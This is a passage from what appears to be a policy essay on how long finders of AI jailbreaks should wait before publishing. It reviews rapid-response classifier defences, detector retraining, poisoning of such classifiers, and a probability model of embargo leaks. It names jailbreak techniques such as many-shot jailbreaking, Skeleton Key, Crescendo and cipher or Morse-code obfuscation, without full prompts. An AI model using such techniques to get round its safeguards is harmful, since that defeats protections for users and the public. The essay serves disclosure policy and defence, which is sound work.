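They used six types of attack, including many-shot jailbreaking, Skeleton Key and Crescendo, against GPT-4o and two smaller open models. The strongest of their five defences worked as follows:

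1. The defender collects one or more successful examples of each type of attack.
2. A language model summarises the strategy in each example and imitates it for other harmful requests, with about 1,000 attempts per type.
3. The defender fine-tunes a classifier on these imitations together with ordinary user requests.
4. The defender adjusts the classifier's threshold so that it refuses ordinary requests about as often as before.

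The team then tested the classifier on new requests that used either the same attacks or variants it had not seen. For example, one attack originally hid requests in a simple letter cipher, and its variant used Morse code. With one example of each type, the defence cut the average attack success rate by 99.6 per cent on the familiar attacks and 93.6 per cent on the variants. When the team trained the classifier on the original examples alone, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 1.3 per cent when the training included all the imitations.

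This result should make developers more willing to accept short fix windows, but the study measured how many examples a defender needs, not how many days a company takes to test and release an update. The researchers also chose the variants themselves, whereas a real attacker would keep changing the prompt until something worked. They trained and tested the classifier on ordinary requests from the same collection, so they may have underestimated how often it would refuse other users. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a fast response may be inadequate when a single harmful answer could cause serious damage.

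Later work supports the general approach. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and found that it missed 0.2 per cent of attacks at first but 5.5 per cent nine months later. In another comparison, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels reduced the share of missed attacks from 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Retraining worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually. The researchers expect it to fail against completely new ones, which an advance warning would usually concern. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flagged prompts unlike those in its training data and blocked all the attacks in its tests after a median of two updates.

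Updating too automatically is also risky. Anthropic uses rapid response in its own safeguards, but *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who submits doctored examples can corrupt the updated classifier. A developer should therefore allow time to check a stranger's report before training on it.

### Does fixing jailbreaks take long-term work?

Google has been more pessimistic about quick fixes. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote that any model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) said that Google's safety teams use reports of harmful content for "long-term, model-wide safety training". Google has also said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gleave and Barton-Cooper disputed this in AI Frontiers,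 arguing that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. Peng and colleagues found essentially the same thing.

Google is right that no update will make a model immune to every future jailbreak, but Gleave and Barton-Cooper are also right that a developer can often make a reported jailbreak much less effective within weeks. The second point matters more for a fix window, because the finder is about to publish one specific attack, and waiting for a model to be immune to all of them would mean never publishing.

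Google was mainly explaining why its bug bounty excludes jailbreaks, and didn't propose a longer embargo. Brown and Jaycox also wrote that Google applies its usual disclosure rules to generative AI, asking finders for "reasonable notice" but not trying to control what they publish. They didn't say how many days that meant.

### A simple model of secrecy

An embargo becomes less likely to hold with each extra day and each extra recipient. A simple model, with rates invented for illustration, shows how the two compare. Suppose that n companies know about an attack and that each has a small daily chance a of leaking it. Outsiders have a daily chance r of finding it themselves. If these risks are independent and never change, the chance that the attack is still secret after T days is

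P = exp(−(na + r)T)

CERT/CC named eight companies in its 2025 notice. With eight recipients, a = 0.0005 (one in 2,000) and r = 0.005 (one in 200), the total daily risk is 8 × 0.0005 + 0.005 = 0.009, or just under 1 per cent. Over 45 days, the exponent is −0.009 × 45 = −0.405, which gives a 67 per cent chance that the attack stays secret. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of recipients.

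| Recipients | Still secret after 14 days | After 45 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 78% | 61% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% | 56% |
| 8 | 88% | 67% | 44% |
| 20 | 81% | 51% | 26% |

At these rates, shortening the window protects secrecy more than telling fewer companies does. A finder who planned to tell eight companies and wait 90 days could raise the chance of secrecy from 44 to 67 per cent by waiting only 45 days. Telling three companies instead of eight would raise it only to 56 per cent and leave five affected developers without a warning. Even without leaks, rediscovery would reduce the chance of secrecy to 64 per cent after 90 days.

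The result depends heavily on r, which nobody has measured for jailbreaks. Codenomicon found Heartbleed 12 days after Google had a patch, and a second team was collecting data on OpenAI's API within about three months of the first team's warning. These cases can't give us a rate, because people hear about embargoes that broke or nearly broke more often than about those that held. If outsiders needed ten days on average to find a flaw, as might happen with a flaw that AI tools find easily, r would be 0.1, and the chance of keeping it secret among eight companies for 14 days would be 23 per cent.

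### What the model leaves out

Leaks are not fully independent. If all eight companies receive the report through one platform, a break-in there exposes it however careful each company is. The risk also changes over time and may jump when the first developer deploys a fix that attackers can notice, or when a new AI model makes the flaw easier to find. A company that shares the report with 200 engineers is also more likely to leak it than one that tells five.

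The model also assigns the same harm to every rediscovery. A researcher who finds the attack and reports it privately does little harm, but a criminal may use it for months without anyone else knowing it has been rediscovered.

Most importantly, the formula leaves out what happens after publication, so it can't identify the best date. Suppose a developer needs 60 days to build a fix, and anyone who learns of the attack early uses it immediately. With eight recipients and the same rates as before, attackers would have a working attack for an average of about 14 days if the finder waited for the fix, and about 34 days if the finder published on day 30 without it. But if the deadline led the developer to finish by day 30, the average would fall to about 4 days.

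In this example, a 30-day deadline reduces harm only if the developer meets it more than about two thirds of the time. Only a third of the fixes on Project Zero's 2026 list took 30 days or less, which supports its decision to shorten the deadline gradually. Developers of hosted models should find 30 days easier to meet if a classifier update is enough. The calculation assumes that a fix ends the danger completely, but this rarely happens with a jailbreak, and never with open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

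### Choosing when to publish, and how much

A finder can publish on a fixed date, set the date according to severity, release the details in stages, or publish early if the attack leaks. The table compares how these rules would work for three kinds of flaw.

| Rule | Hosted model, fixed in days | Hosted model, only partly fixable | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Prevents delay, but may keep the finding secret longer than necessary | Forces a decision, but the attack may still work | Gives hosts time to add filters |
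| Deadline set by severity | Speeds up work on serious flaws | May publish the worst attacks first | Can't make old copies safe |
| Stages, with the prompt withheld | Lets others study the attack at little risk | Limits use by unskilled attackers | Limits use by unskilled attackers |
| Early publication after a leak | Warns developers who were left out | Spreads partial defences quickly | Tells companies to add filters or switch models |

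For a flaw that developers can fix in days, a fixed deadline of about 30 days seems reasonable. Anthropic's classifier took at most 18 days, so a 30-day deadline would leave at least 12 for testing variants and dealing with a slow reply. Under the model, the chance that eight recipients keep the flaw secret for 30 days is 76 per cent. The companies that CERT/CC warned in 2025 got between 17 and 50 days, so a finder should also try to warn everyone at the same time.

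The parties can publish before the deadline if everyone is ready. Project Zero releases details early if the company that received the report asks it to. If the attack affects several developers, all of them should have to agree, or the first to finish its fix could expose the others. It is also a mistake to treat a long deadline as a target, as OpenAI and Google apparently did with the 2024 attack on their APIs.

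A flaw that can only be partly fixed, such as many-shot jailbreaking, is harder to handle because the attack will probably still work sometimes when the deadline arrives. An extension makes sense if a developer can show that a better defence is close, but otherwise it mostly gives outsiders more time to find the attack. Publishing in stages works better for these flaws. At the deadline, the finder can describe the mechanism, the affected models, the attack's success rate on each and the defences that helped, while sharing the working prompt only with developers and trusted researchers. Gleave and Barton-Cooper's proposed limits on non-disclosure agreements would allow this.

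Software companies are moving away from staged publication because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Project Zero dropped its extra 30 days for this reason. Anthropic will still wait after a patch comes out before sharing full technical details, but it is cutting that delay from 45 days to 30. Attackers can't make the same comparison with a hosted model's classifier because they can't download it, so withholding the prompt should protect users for longer.

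Severity is a poor guide to the publication date. Anthropic's new policy gives the most serious software flaws the shortest window, which makes sense when users have a patch to install and need to know that it is urgent. Applied to jailbreaks, the same rule would give attackers the most dangerous methods first, such as one that helps people make biological weapons, and users would have nothing to install. Silvanovich opposes using severity even for software, because severity affects how much damage a flaw could do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Companies can also dispute a rating, as they did over Fable 5. A high rating should make developers work faster and finders publish less detail, but it shouldn't bring the publication date forward.

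When a model's weights are open, no deadline protects existing copies, so the window should depend on when the developer will release the next version and when the main cloud hosts can add filters. A new version due in 40 days is probably worth waiting for, but there is little reason to wait a year for people to stop using the old one. Withholding the attack prompt mainly helps companies whose customers can reach the model only through a chatbot.

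A leak should override any of these schedules. Project Zero publishes its details immediately once someone else has made a flaw public. Someone who has found a jailbreak should at least send the full report to every affected developer on the day of the leak and publish the defences, since secrecy would now mainly disadvantage developers who hadn't been warned. They don't need to reprint a prompt that only a small online group has seen.

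A second private report, like the one OpenSSL received about Heartbleed, calls for a smaller change because it doesn't show that criminals have the attack. The first finder can ask the second to join the embargo, then move the publication date up, perhaps to a week away if the main developers already have a working filter. If there are signs that attackers are using the jailbreak, the seven-day limit that Project Zero and Anthropic apply to software is a sensible starting point. A developer may not be able to train and test a good classifier in a week, but it can block the known prompts and suspend the accounts that use them.
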